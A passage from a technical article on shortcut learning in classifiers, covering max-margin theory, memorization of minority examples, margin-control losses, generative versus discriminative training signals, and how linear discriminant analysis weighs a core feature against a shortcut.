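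A penalty on the squared weights did not fix this. In a version with 800 dimensions, the best penalty brought test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it. With $B=10$, the shortcut needs only a tenth of the weight that the core feature needs to give a margin of 1, so a tight limit on the weights favors the shortcut. A neural network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples, also scored below chance.

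### Why memorizing can be cheaper than learning

Of the classifiers that fit the data, the max-margin classifier has the smallest squared norm. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its squared norm is 1.

The alternative starts with a weight of $1/B$ on the shortcut, for a squared norm of only $1/B^2$. This gives every majority example a margin of 1 and every minority example a margin of $-1$. The minority examples then need another 2 each, which can come from the noise. Suppose there are $k$ of them and $d$ noise dimensions, and set the noise weights to

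$$w_\epsilon = \frac{2}{d}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{minority}} y_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

The squared length of each noise vector is about $d$, so these weights add about 2 to the margin of each minority example. In many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the margins of the majority examples change only by random amounts of around $2\sqrt{k/d}$. The total squared norm is roughly

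$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

With $B=10$, 50 minority examples and 10,000 noise dimensions, this comes to 0.03. Compensating for the random overlaps raises the value somewhat but leaves it far below 1. Memorizing the 50 exceptions to the shortcut therefore requires a much smaller weight norm than using the feature that is always right.

Puli and colleagues' first theorem makes this trade-off rigorous. It also takes account of classifiers that mix the core feature with the shortcut and the noise. If the minority is less than a tenth of the examples, the number of dimensions is large enough compared with the minority, and $B$ is large enough, then with high probability the max-margin classifier satisfies

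$$B\,w_{\text{shortcut}} > w_{\text{core}} .$$

On a new minority example, the shortcut outweighs the core feature and the memorized noise is as likely to hurt as to help, so accuracy on such examples is no better than chance.

The theorem explains the mechanism much better than it predicts results. One constant in the proof is above five million, so for 1,000 examples with a single minority example, the theorem formally requires more than 40 million dimensions. The experiment had about 100 minority examples and 298 noise dimensions. The rough count above gives about 1.35 for the shortcut plus noise and a lower value, 1, for the core feature, so training should eventually have favored the core feature. Incomplete convergence, or an optimizer with a different bias, may have contributed to the poor result.

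*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of the noise by removing it from a very similar task. The model still learned the shortcut first. But once it had fitted the majority examples, it could fit the minority examples only by using the core feature, so it switched to that feature and classified new examples correctly. With the noise put back, the model memorized the minority examples and kept relying on the shortcut.

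Trained networks behave similarly. For example, the CelebA network of Sagawa and colleagues fitted the rare training photographs but failed on most new ones like them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that in linearized networks, a strong enough shortcut initially raises the loss on minority examples, so the network has to recover from this increase to fit them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the later recovery to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on minority examples but have little effect on the majority.

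Bayat and colleagues also used this diagnosis to design a remedy. They train two networks on separate halves of the data and record what each predicts for the half it has not seen. A network can't have memorized those examples, so its predictions mostly reflect the shortcut. They then calibrate these predictions and add their logarithms to the final classifier's outputs during training. This lowers the loss where the held-out prediction was right and raises it where it was wrong. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA and from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds.

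### Geometric and statistical skew

The minority may also be easy to fit for reasons other than noise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature always determines the label and the shortcut takes only two values. They found two separate ways training can go wrong.

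They call the first geometric skew. A large group of examples usually contains some hard ones, with a weak core feature, while a small group may contain none. Suppose that the core feature has a strength of 1 in the hardest majority example but at least 4 in every minority example, and that the shortcut has a strength of 2. The max-margin classifier has to satisfy

$$w_c + 2w_s \ge 1, \qquad 4w_c - 2w_s \ge 1,$$

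where $w_c$ is the core feature's weight and $w_s$ the shortcut's. Setting $w_s=0$ requires $w_c=1$, for a squared norm of 1. The smallest solution is $w_c=0.4$ and $w_s=0.3$, with a squared norm of 0.25. The shortcut helps with the hard majority examples, and the minority examples are easy enough to be classified correctly anyway. But on a new example with a core feature of strength 1 and a misleading shortcut, the score is $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, which is wrong.

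Nagarajan and colleagues checked the premise on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and found that a max-margin classifier needed a larger norm to fit more examples. They didn't explain why, but suspected that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples. Memorization can produce the same gap, because it takes less noise to fit a few examples than many.

The other failure, statistical skew, can occur even when the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. In their simplest case, the core feature and the shortcut both have a strength of 1, and the core feature is always right. The constraints are $w_c + w_s \ge 1$ and $w_c - w_s \ge 1$, and the smallest solution is $w_c=1$, $w_s=0$. How often the shortcut is right makes no difference to this solution, but it does affect how training gets there. If the shortcut is right in a share $p$ of the examples and the loss is $e^{-m}$,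 which behaves much like cross-entropy at large margins, the weights at time $t$ satisfy

$$w_c + w_s = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_c - w_s = \ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

For $p=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, they develop as follows:

| Training time $t$ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 62% |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 37% |
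| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 11% |

The model learns the shortcut early, and the shortcut's weight never decreases. The shortcut only becomes less important as the core weight grows, and that growth is logarithmic because the gradient keeps shrinking. Training stopped at any realistic point therefore leaves some reliance on the shortcut. In this example the core feature always outweighs the shortcut, so the model would make mistakes only if the shortcut became stronger or the core feature became weaker in new data.

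To look for statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset where every image appeared once with a helpful shortcut and once with a misleading one. They then duplicated the helpful versions until they outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change a linear model's max-margin classifier, because they add no new constraints. Yet networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for gradient descent on imbalanced groups, a lower bound on the additional training needed to get beyond a predictor that has mostly learned the majority's traits.

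Giving minority examples more weight in the loss reduces statistical skew, but a linear model trained on separable data still converges to the same max-margin classifier. Discarding majority examples can change that classifier because it removes constraints, but it leaves less data to learn from.

### Making the margins equal

A max-margin classifier must have a margin of at least 1 on every training example, but some margins can be much larger than others. Puli and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if their linear task has fewer dimensions than examples, the only classifier with the same margin $b$ on every training example has a weight of $b$ on the core feature and zero on everything else.

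Equal margins require the weights to satisfy one equation per example, $y_i\,w^\top x_i = b$, with one unknown per dimension. Since the noise is random and there are more equations than unknowns, there is at most one solution. The core feature is equally strong in every example, so using it alone is a solution, and therefore the only one. The shortcut gets no weight because using it would raise the majority margins and lower the minority margins, and the noise weights can't correct this for all the examples at once.

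Cross-entropy can't produce equal margins by itself, because a larger margin always means a lower loss. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed "margin control" losses, which fall as the margin grows up to some point and rise beyond it. One of them, called σ-stitch, follows cross-entropy up to a margin of $u$ and then mirrors it:

$$\ell(m) = \begin{cases} \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) & \text{if } m \le u,\\[2pt] \log\left(1+e^{-(2u-m)}\right) & \text{if } m > u. \end{cases}$$

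One margin-control loss is lowest when every margin equals $u$. Another adds a penalty of $\lambda\log(1+f(x)^2)$ to cross-entropy. Spectral decoupling, which penalizes $f(x)^2$, is also a form of margin control. On the linear task, margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 epochs.

They also trained networks on standard datasets and measured worst-group accuracy. The validation examples, set aside for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, had group labels in one case and only class labels in the other.

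| Loss | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% |

These figures are averages over only two runs, and cross-entropy's 72.8% on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The margin-control losses also had separate settings for each class, which may explain part of the gain on CelebA, as in the earlier test of spectral decoupling. Still, the losses beat cross-entropy on both datasets in both settings, and training took no longer.

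It is less clear that they work for the reason the theorem gives. The theorem requires more examples than dimensions, but these networks have far more parameters than examples. In that case, many classifiers can have equal margins, including some that combine the shortcut with memorized noise. The best CelebA network trained with cross-entropy came from epoch 13, when its training loss was still about 0.4, far from the max-margin limit. Cross-entropy's worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate (the step size) and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing, imitating margin control.

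Equal margins also make sense only if the core feature determines the label. If some labels are wrong or ambiguous, a model has to memorize those examples to give them the same positive margin as the rest.

Within those limits, the results weaken the case that discriminative training itself causes shortcuts. The margin-control classifiers learn to predict the label from the input without modeling the input, and changing how the loss treats large margins was enough to reduce their reliance on the shortcut. Cross-entropy may therefore be more to blame. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier, also favors equal margins, so some of the benefit of generative training might be available without modeling the whole input. To justify their extra computation, generative classifiers would have to beat discriminative classifiers trained with these better losses as well as those trained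 with plain cross-entropy.

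## Why a likelihood loss keeps sending a signal for every feature

Margin control limits how much a network gains from confidence in the shortcut. In the simplest generative models, the shortcut does not affect how the model learns the core feature. The second of the four claims is that the likelihood loss keeps producing a gradient for every feature the model still predicts badly. A few lines of algebra prove this for features that are independent given the label and have separate parameters. In neural networks, features share parameters, and the evidence for the claim is much weaker.

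### Independent features with separate parameters

If the features are independent given the label, the probability of the input is a product over features, and the likelihood loss is a sum:

$$-\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_j -\log p(x_j \mid y).$$

Suppose the model also has separate parameters for each feature. Then the core feature's parameters appear in only one term of the sum, so their gradient comes from that term alone.

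Let each feature be Gaussian, with a mean $\mu_{k,j}$ for feature $j$ under label $k$ and a fixed within-class variance $\sigma_j^2$ (how much the feature varies among examples with the same label). The term for feature $j$ is then $(x_j-\mu_{y,j})^2/2\sigma_j^2$ plus a constant. One step of gradient descent on an example with label $y$ changes the mean by

$$\Delta\mu_{y,j} = \eta\,\frac{x_j-\mu_{y,j}}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

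The step moves the mean towards the value in the example. Under cross-entropy, the update to each weight contained the shared factor $1/(1+e^m)$, so each feature affected the updates for all the others. Here, the right-hand side does not depend on the other features or on whether the model already classifies the example correctly.

The updates to $\mu_{y,j}$ average out to zero only once it equals the true class mean, so the loss keeps sending a signal for each feature until the model has learned that feature's mean. With very small steps and a starting value of zero, $\mu_{y,j}$ has covered a share $1-e^{-t/\sigma_j^2}$ of the distance to the true mean after training time $t$. If the shortcut has class means of $\pm 3$, the core feature has class means of $\pm 1$ and both have a variance of 1, the model has covered 95% of the distance for both by $t=3$. Removing the shortcut from the data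 would not change how the model learns the core feature. By contrast, in the linear model trained with cross-entropy, a shortcut three times as strong as the core feature reduced the core feature's margin from 2.6 to 0.5.

The two losses also differ in which examples provide the signal for the core feature. Under the likelihood loss, each matched Waterbirds picture contributes as much to the core feature's mean as a mismatched one, so matched pictures supply about 95% of the signal. Under cross-entropy, they supplied only half of the much smaller signal that remained once the shortcut's weight had settled.

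### Where the extra signal comes from

Rearranging Bayes' rule shows what the likelihood loss adds to cross-entropy:

$$\log p(x\mid y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y).$$

The first term on the right is negative cross-entropy, and the last term is constant if the prior is fixed. The two objectives therefore differ by $\log p(x)$, where $p(x)=\sum_k p(k)\,p(x\mid k)$ is the model's probability for the input regardless of label.

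For two Gaussian classes, each part of the gradient has a simple form. Let $x$ now be the list of all features, $\mu_k$ the list of their means in class $k$, and $\sigma^2$ a fixed variance that all features share in both classes. Moving $\mu_k$ changes only the class-$k$ term of the sum for $p(x)$. The derivative of that term is the term itself times $(x-\mu_k)/\sigma^2$. Dividing by $p(x)$ to get the derivative of the logarithm turns the term into $p(k\mid x)$:

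$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \mu_k} = p(k\mid x)\,\frac{x-\mu_k}{\sigma^2}.$$

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, calls $p(k\mid x)$ the "responsibility" of class $k$ for the example. Since $\log p(y\mid x)$ equals $\log p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$ minus $\log p(x)$, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial \mu_k} = \big(\mathbf{1}_{k=y} - p(k\mid x)\big)\,\frac{x-\mu_k}{\sigma^2},$$

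where $\mathbf{1}_{k=y}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Classification-risk-optimal label acquisition*, derive the same split for any number of Gaussian classes, each with its own covariance. They use it to work out how much a label adds to what the features alone reveal about the parameters.

The table gives the number that multiplies $(x-\mu_k)/\sigma^2$ in each part of the gradient.

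| Probability of the correct label | Correct class: from $\log p(y\mid x)$ | Correct class: from $\log p(x)$ | Correct class: total | Other class: from $\log p(y\mid x)$ | Other class: from $\log p(x)$ | Other class: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

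The dark-haired man whom the model labels "not blond" with probability 0.99 belongs in the third row. The discriminative part of the gradient is almost zero for both the hair and the face. The part from $\log p(x)$ has grown by exactly as much as the discriminative part has shrunk.

The label does not appear in $\log p(x)$, so the model's own probabilities determine which class mean this term moves. On a majority example, the shortcut points to the correct class, so $\log p(x)$ moves the correct mean. The last row shows a minority example, such as a landbird on water that the model takes for a waterbird. Here $\log p(x)$ mostly pulls the waterbird mean towards a picture of a landbird, and the discriminative part cancels that pull. The model therefore needs $\log p(x)$ for most of the signal on examples where the shortcut is right, and the discriminative part, which uses the label, to correct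 the rest.

*Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) compares the two gradients and describes the discriminative constraint as weaker because it involves the scores of all classes together. The correct class only needs to score higher than the others, and many sets of scores satisfy that. Generative training constrains the score of each class separately.

### When features share parameters

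A Gaussian model already loses the clean separation if it includes correlations between features. In Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan's formulas, the gradient for a class mean is $\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$ among examples with the same label. With $\Sigma$ fixed, the update to the core feature's mean is

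$$\Delta\mu_{\text{core}} = \frac{\eta}{1-r^2}\Big[(x_{\text{core}}-\mu_{\text{core}}) - r\,(x_{\text{short}}-\mu_{\text{short}})\Big].$$

The second term depends on how badly the model currently fits the shortcut. If $r=0.5$, the true means are 1 for the core feature and 3 for the shortcut, and the model starts from zero, the average of the bracket is $1-0.5\times3=-0.5$. The model's mean for the core feature therefore first moves in the wrong direction. By $t=3$ it has covered 73% of the distance to its correct value, compared with 95% for uncorrelated features. This interference disappears as the model learns the shortcut, and both means end up at their correct values. Starvation under cross-entropy is quite different, because learning the shortcut causes it.

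In a neural network, the same parameter may help predict the hair, the face and the wall behind. Its gradient is the sum of the contributions from all three, which can point in opposite directions. When they do, a large contribution from the wall can outweigh a small one from the hair.

When a model's capacity is limited, a likelihood loss can stop sending a signal for some features. For example, a linear model might have to compress two independent features, with variances of 9 and 1, into a single number and then reconstruct both. It gets the lowest squared error by keeping the first feature and discarding the second. At that minimum the gradient is zero, although the model has learned nothing about the second feature. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) shows that this can matter for images, because the directions that explain most of the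 variation between pixels are the least informative ones for recognizing what a picture shows. Backgrounds, finer distinctions between classes and higher resolution make this mismatch worse.

The effect of $\log p(x)$ also depends on which parameters it acts on. Li and colleagues in effect tested this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. They trained an autoregressive model in the pseudo-generative arrangement, with the label at the end of the text. This model did not get the same benefit as one trained with the likelihood loss, even though, by the identity above, the sum of its losses for $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ differs from that loss only by the constant $\log p(y)$. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% for a model with the same architecture trained on $p(y\mid x)$ alone. With the label at the start, worst-group accuracy was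 61.4%, though average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 79.8%.

Li and colleagues concluded that generative training does not help merely by teaching the network better features in general. The Gaussian model suggests a more specific explanation. There, $p(x)$ is a sum over the classes, so raising it changes the class means. In a network that reads the label last, $p(x)$ doesn't involve the label at all. Its gradient can improve the network's knowledge of English without teaching it how toxic and harmless comments differ. (With other models, Kasa and colleagues found that putting the label last improved worst-group accuracy on the same dataset, so this explanation is at best incomplete.)

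Even when the label comes first, a continuing signal may not be enough to prevent shortcut learning. Kasa and colleagues found that a neural network trained on $p(x\mid y)$ did worse on the worst group than a discriminative network of similar size, using Gaussian data with a core feature, a shortcut and noise.

### Gradient norms on CivilComments

Li and colleagues also looked for the lasting signal directly. For each training comment, they computed the norm of the gradient, meaning its overall length across all the network's parameters:

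$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i)\rVert_2 .$$

They averaged these norms separately over the majority group and the minority group they chose, toxic comments about Black people. Gradient sizes can differ greatly between architectures, so they divided each model's averages by its majority-group average at epoch 5. The resulting curves show how the signal changes over training and how the two groups compare within a model, but not which model had the larger gradient in absolute terms.

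In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient norm quickly fell to almost zero, while the minority group's started high and eventually decayed as well. In the generative model, the two groups' norms stayed very similar and rose slightly throughout training. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that a generative objective helps the model learn more from examples both with and without the shortcut.

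The discriminative curves are good evidence for the first claim, because a gradient whose norm is near zero is near zero for every parameter, including any that could help detect the core feature. The late decay of the minority gradient also fits with the network memorizing the minority examples, though it would look the same if the network had learned to classify them properly.

The generative curves are much weaker evidence for the second claim. We can't infer the gradient for any particular parameter from a large norm, so the gradient might come almost entirely from features unrelated to toxicity. Li and colleagues note that the norm for a single example never reaches zero, because there is always some way to make that example more likely.

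Suppose the Gaussian model has 1,000 features with a variance of 1 and has learned all the class means perfectly. The *average* gradient is zero, and the model has nothing left to learn. But the gradient for a single example is $x-\mu_y$, with a typical length of $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.62. If the model had learned every mean except that of the core feature, which was off by one standard deviation, the typical length would be $\sqrt{1001}$, or 31.64. Learning the core feature would reduce the measured norm by only 0.05%.

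The generative model predicts every token in a comment, and most tokens are words that people use in both toxic and harmless comments. No model can predict these words with certainty, so each comment keeps producing a gradient. If these ordinary words account for most of the gradient norm, majority and minority comments would also have similar norms whether or not the model was learning what makes a comment toxic. Dividing by the norm at epoch 5 doesn't show how much of the gradient comes from ordinary words and how much comes from features related to toxicity.

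The slight rise over training is no sign of core features either. *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD* (2024) reports the same pattern in ordinary language modeling, with no shortcut under study. As the training loss fell, the average gradient norm rose. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, explains one cause. When a model makes a single pass through a large and inherently noisy dataset, the gradient doesn't approach zero even near the minimum, and its size depends mostly on noise and on the scaling in the network's normalization layers. For layers followed by normalization, weight decay pushes the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm towards

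$$\sqrt{2\lambda/\gamma},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $\gamma$ the learning rate. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and cutting it to a quarter doubles this ratio.

In Defazio's main example, the gradient norm of a language model with 120 million parameters more than doubled late in training. Adjusting the weight decay to the schedule removed most of the increase and also lowered the loss. The increase appeared only in a very long run, so the same effect may not explain the rise on CivilComments. But the example shows that a gradient norm can grow for reasons unrelated to what the model still has to learn.

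A better test would average the gradients before taking the norm, which would cancel much of the noise, and would look only at parameters or directions that affect the comparison between labels. The label usually contributes little to the likelihood of a whole text, so the part of the gradient that affects this comparison could shrink a great deal while the total norm stayed the same.

### Signal and noise in a small diffusion model

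Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, studied the question in a setting where they could follow what a network learns step by step. Each example in their model consists of two patches:

$$x = [\,v_y,\; \xi\,].$$

The first patch is the signal. It is one of two fixed vectors, $v_{+1}$ or $v_{-1}$, which are perpendicular and equally long, and it reveals the label perfectly. The second patch is random Gaussian noise $\xi$ with $d$ dimensions and a standard deviation of $\sigma_\xi$, unrelated to the label and different in every example. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the lengths of the two patches:

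$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{d}}.$$

The results depend on $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. $n$ matters because many examples push the network towards the same signal, while each noise patch occurs only once. With enough examples, a weak signal can therefore influence training as much as strong noise.

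Han and colleagues compared two small two-layer networks. In both, a neuron with weights $w$ responds to a patch with the squared inner product of $w$ and the patch. The classifier adds up these responses with fixed signs and trains with logistic loss. The denoiser reuses each neuron's weights to build its output and trains to predict the noise that a diffusion process has added to the example. They measured learning by the size of the inner products $\langle w, v\rangle$ and $\langle w, \xi_i\rangle$.

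In the classifier, the push towards a patch is proportional to how strongly the neuron already responds to it, so early in training each step multiplies the inner product by a factor slightly above one. In the denoiser, each step adds a roughly constant amount. If the signal in the classifier grows by 2% per step and the noise by 3%, the noise has grown 7 times as much as the signal after 200 steps and about 50 times as much after 400. If the denoiser adds to the signal and the noise in a ratio of 2 to 3, their growth stays in that ratio.

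As a result, the classifier switches sharply between two outcomes. Han and colleagues proved that if $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is above some constant, the classifier reaches a low training loss by learning the signal, while its response to the noise stays close to zero. Below another, smaller constant, the classifier fits the noise and barely learns the signal. The denoiser has no such switch. Along its training path there is a point where the gradient is zero and

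$$\frac{|\langle w, v\rangle|}{|\langle w, \xi_i\rangle|} \approx n\cdot\text{SNR}^2,$$

up to a constant factor. It learns both patches, in proportion to how much each contributes to training.

In the classifier, one patch takes the lead during the first phase because its growth compounds faster. Starvation does not decide this outcome, since the factor from the logistic loss stays above a fixed constant throughout that phase. The factor shrinks only in the second phase, when the loss falls, and the gap from the first phase then persists. LaBonte and Muthukumar found a similar order of events for shortcuts in the XOR task, where starvation prolonged an early lead.

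The contrast depends on the networks' second layers and activation functions as well as the loss. The classifier's second layer is fixed, while the denoiser's changes together with the first. The denoiser's additive growth also depends on the squared response, because averaging over the added noise turns the square into a term linear in $\langle w, x\rangle$. A different activation function could change how either network's responses grow.

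To test the theory, the researchers generated 30 examples with 1,000 dimensions per patch and trained networks with 20 neurons. At $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2=0.75$, the classifier's response to the noise grew much faster than its response to the signal over roughly the first 20 steps. It eventually classified every training example correctly but got about 50% of the test examples right, no better than guessing. At $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2=6.75$, it learned mostly the signal and classified both sets perfectly. The denoiser learned both the signal and the noise in each case.

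They also tried three values in between, and the classifier learned signal and noise about equally at $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2=3$. According to their update rules, the two growth rates are equal at 2, because only half of the examples contain each signal. The noise patches were longer than the signal, so the initial responses to them were larger, which may explain why the balance was at 3 instead. The agreement is surprisingly close, given that the theorems require $d$ to be at least on the order of $n^7m^5$, where $m$ is the number of neurons, and $n^7m^5$ is about $7\times10^{16}$ in this experiment.

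A second experiment used handwritten zeros and ones, 50 of each. The researchers scaled each digit's brightness and attached a patch of random noise of the same size. With the digits at a tenth of their normal brightness, the classifier learned mainly the noise, and its test accuracy was around 50%. At half brightness, it learned mainly the digits and classified almost every test image correctly. The denoiser reconstructed both digit and noise in both cases. Repeating the experiment with all ten digits at a tenth of their normal brightness gave the same pattern.

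Han and colleagues' model contains no shortcut, although they connect these results to shortcut learning. The only feature related to the label always predicts it correctly, and the other feature is pure noise, so "balanced" learning includes learning noise. When the signal is strong, the classifier correctly ignores the noise, while the denoiser still uses part of its capacity on it. When the signal is weak, the denoiser learns more of the signal than the classifier does, but it may still respond more strongly to the noise. Proportionate learning also would not treat a shortcut and a core feature equally. If the same additive rule applied to two equally frequent signals, one three times as strong as the other, the response to the stronger signal would grow nine times as fast.

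The denoiser also never receives the label. It learns about $p(x)$, so it can't classify by Bayes' rule, and the researchers report no accuracy for it. Their theory supports the idea that a generative loss keeps teaching a network about parts of the input that a classifier would neglect, but it doesn't address whether the network learns how those parts depend on the label. Han and colleagues hypothesize that diffusion models may also learn rare or weak features effectively, which would be closer to the case of a core feature behind a shortcut.

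An earlier theory does include competition between features that both predict the label. Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Why Mask-Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*, analyzed networks that learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. In their data, each class has two distinguishing features, such as a car's headlights and wheels. Most examples show both features clearly, and a few show only one. Ordinary supervised training learns only some of the features, which vary with the network's random starting values, and it correctly classifies only about half of new examples that show a single feature. Pan and colleagues proved that training to fill in hidden patches captures both features of every class, and that a classifier built on the resulting network classifies both kinds of example well.

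This is closer to the second claim, since reconstruction reliably learns a feature that supervised training can miss. But both features in this theory are equally trustworthy, so neither is a shortcut. The final classifier also trains with cross-entropy on the reconstructed features, so if one were a shortcut, the classifier could still come to rely on it.

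## How a Gaussian generative classifier weighs the core feature against the shortcut

Learning the core feature helps only if the classifier then relies on it. The fourth claim is that Bayes' rule gives more weight to whichever feature is more consistently associated with the label. We can check this directly for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), because a short formula gives its weights. Li and colleagues compared LDA with logistic regression, a linear model trained with cross-entropy, on artificial data with one core feature and one shortcut.

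### The artificial data

The two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common. Given the label, the features are independent:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal N(y, s^2), \qquad x_{\text{short}} = \begin{cases} yB & \text{with probability } 0.9\\ -yB & \text{with probability } 0.1 \end{cases}, \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The standard deviation $s$ sets how reliable the core feature is. In the main setting, $s=0.15$, a core value must fall 6.7 standard deviations from its mean to have the wrong sign, so the core feature alone is practically always right. At $s=0.6$, it has the wrong sign in 4.8% of examples. The scale $B$ sets the shortcut's size, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ sets how easily a classifier can memorize individual examples. The linear task of Puli and colleagues is very similar, but their core feature does not vary within a class.

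### The weights with unlimited data

LDA models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance that both classes share. For a single feature with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and within-class variance $v$, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid +1)}{p(x\mid -1)} = \frac{(x-\mu_-)^2-(x-\mu_+)^2}{2v} = \frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{v}\left(x-\frac{\mu_++\mu_-}{2}\right).$$

The weight on the feature is therefore the gap between the class means divided by the within-class variance. With several features, the weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the shared covariance matrix. In the artificial data, the features are uncorrelated within each class, so the single-feature formula applies to each separately.

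The core feature has class means of $\pm1$ and a variance of $s^2$. Its weight is $2/s^2$, and it contributes $2/s^2$ to the log-odds when it equals its class mean.

The shortcut has a mean of $0.9B-0.1B=0.8B$ in the positive class and $-0.8B$ in the negative class, a gap of $1.6B$. Its square is always $B^2$, so its within-class variance is $B^2-(0.8B)^2=0.36B^2$. The weight is

$$\frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2}=\frac{4.44}{B},$$

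and the shortcut's value is always $B$ or $-B$, so it contributes 4.44 to the log-odds in one direction or the other. The scale $B$ has dropped out. Making the shortcut ten times larger changes nothing for LDA, whereas it makes the shortcut much cheaper for a max-margin classifier. The noise features have the same mean in both classes and get no weight.

At $s=0.15$ the core feature contributes 88.9 and the shortcut 4.44, so the shortcut hardly matters. At $s=0.6$ the core feature contributes only 5.56. The shortcut contributes more than the core feature once $s$ exceeds $\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.67.

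These contributions determine the accuracy on minority examples, where the shortcut indicates the wrong class. At $s=0.6$, LDA classifies a positive minority example correctly only if the core feature adds more than 4.44, which requires a value above 0.8. This threshold is a third of a standard deviation below the class mean, and 63% of these examples exceed it. The table gives the accuracy on minority examples for LDA, for a classifier that uses the exact probabilities, and for one that uses only the core feature.

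| $s$ | Core contribution | LDA | Exact probabilities | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 22.2 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 9.9 | 88.9% | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.60 | 5.6 | 63.1% | 84.3% | 95.2% |
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 29.9% | 64.5% | 89.4% |

Even the exact classifier loses some minority accuracy, because the shortcut carries information about the training distribution. At $s=0.6$, using the shortcut raises its average accuracy from 95.2% to 97.5%. LDA has lower minority accuracy than the exact classifier and a lower average accuracy of 96.2%.

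### Why LDA counts the shortcut twice

A shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time should contribute $\ln 9 = 2.20$ to the log-odds, by the same arithmetic as in the Waterbirds example. LDA gives it 4.44, about twice as much.

The error comes from treating a feature with two possible values as a Gaussian. A value of $B$ lies a third of a standard deviation from the mean of the positive class and three standard deviations from the mean of the negative class. A value three standard deviations out is rare under a Gaussian, but one negative example in ten actually has that value. The Gaussian log-odds are $(3^2-(1/3)^2)/2=4.44$, or 85 to 1, while a generative classifier that modeled the shortcut as a two-valued feature would give log-odds of 2.20. LDA is misspecified here, meaning its assumed form can't match the true distribution however much data it gets.

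The mistake grows as the shortcut becomes more reliable. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of examples, it contributes $(2p-1)/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$ under LDA, while its exact contribution is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Shortcut agrees with label | Exact contribution | LDA's contribution | Shortcut overtakes core at | Accuracy of core feature alone at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
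| 60% | 0.41 | 0.42 | $s=2.19$ | 67.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.44 | $s=0.67$ | 93.2% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 9.47 | $s=0.46$ | 98.5% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 49.5 | $s=0.20$ | over 99.9999% |

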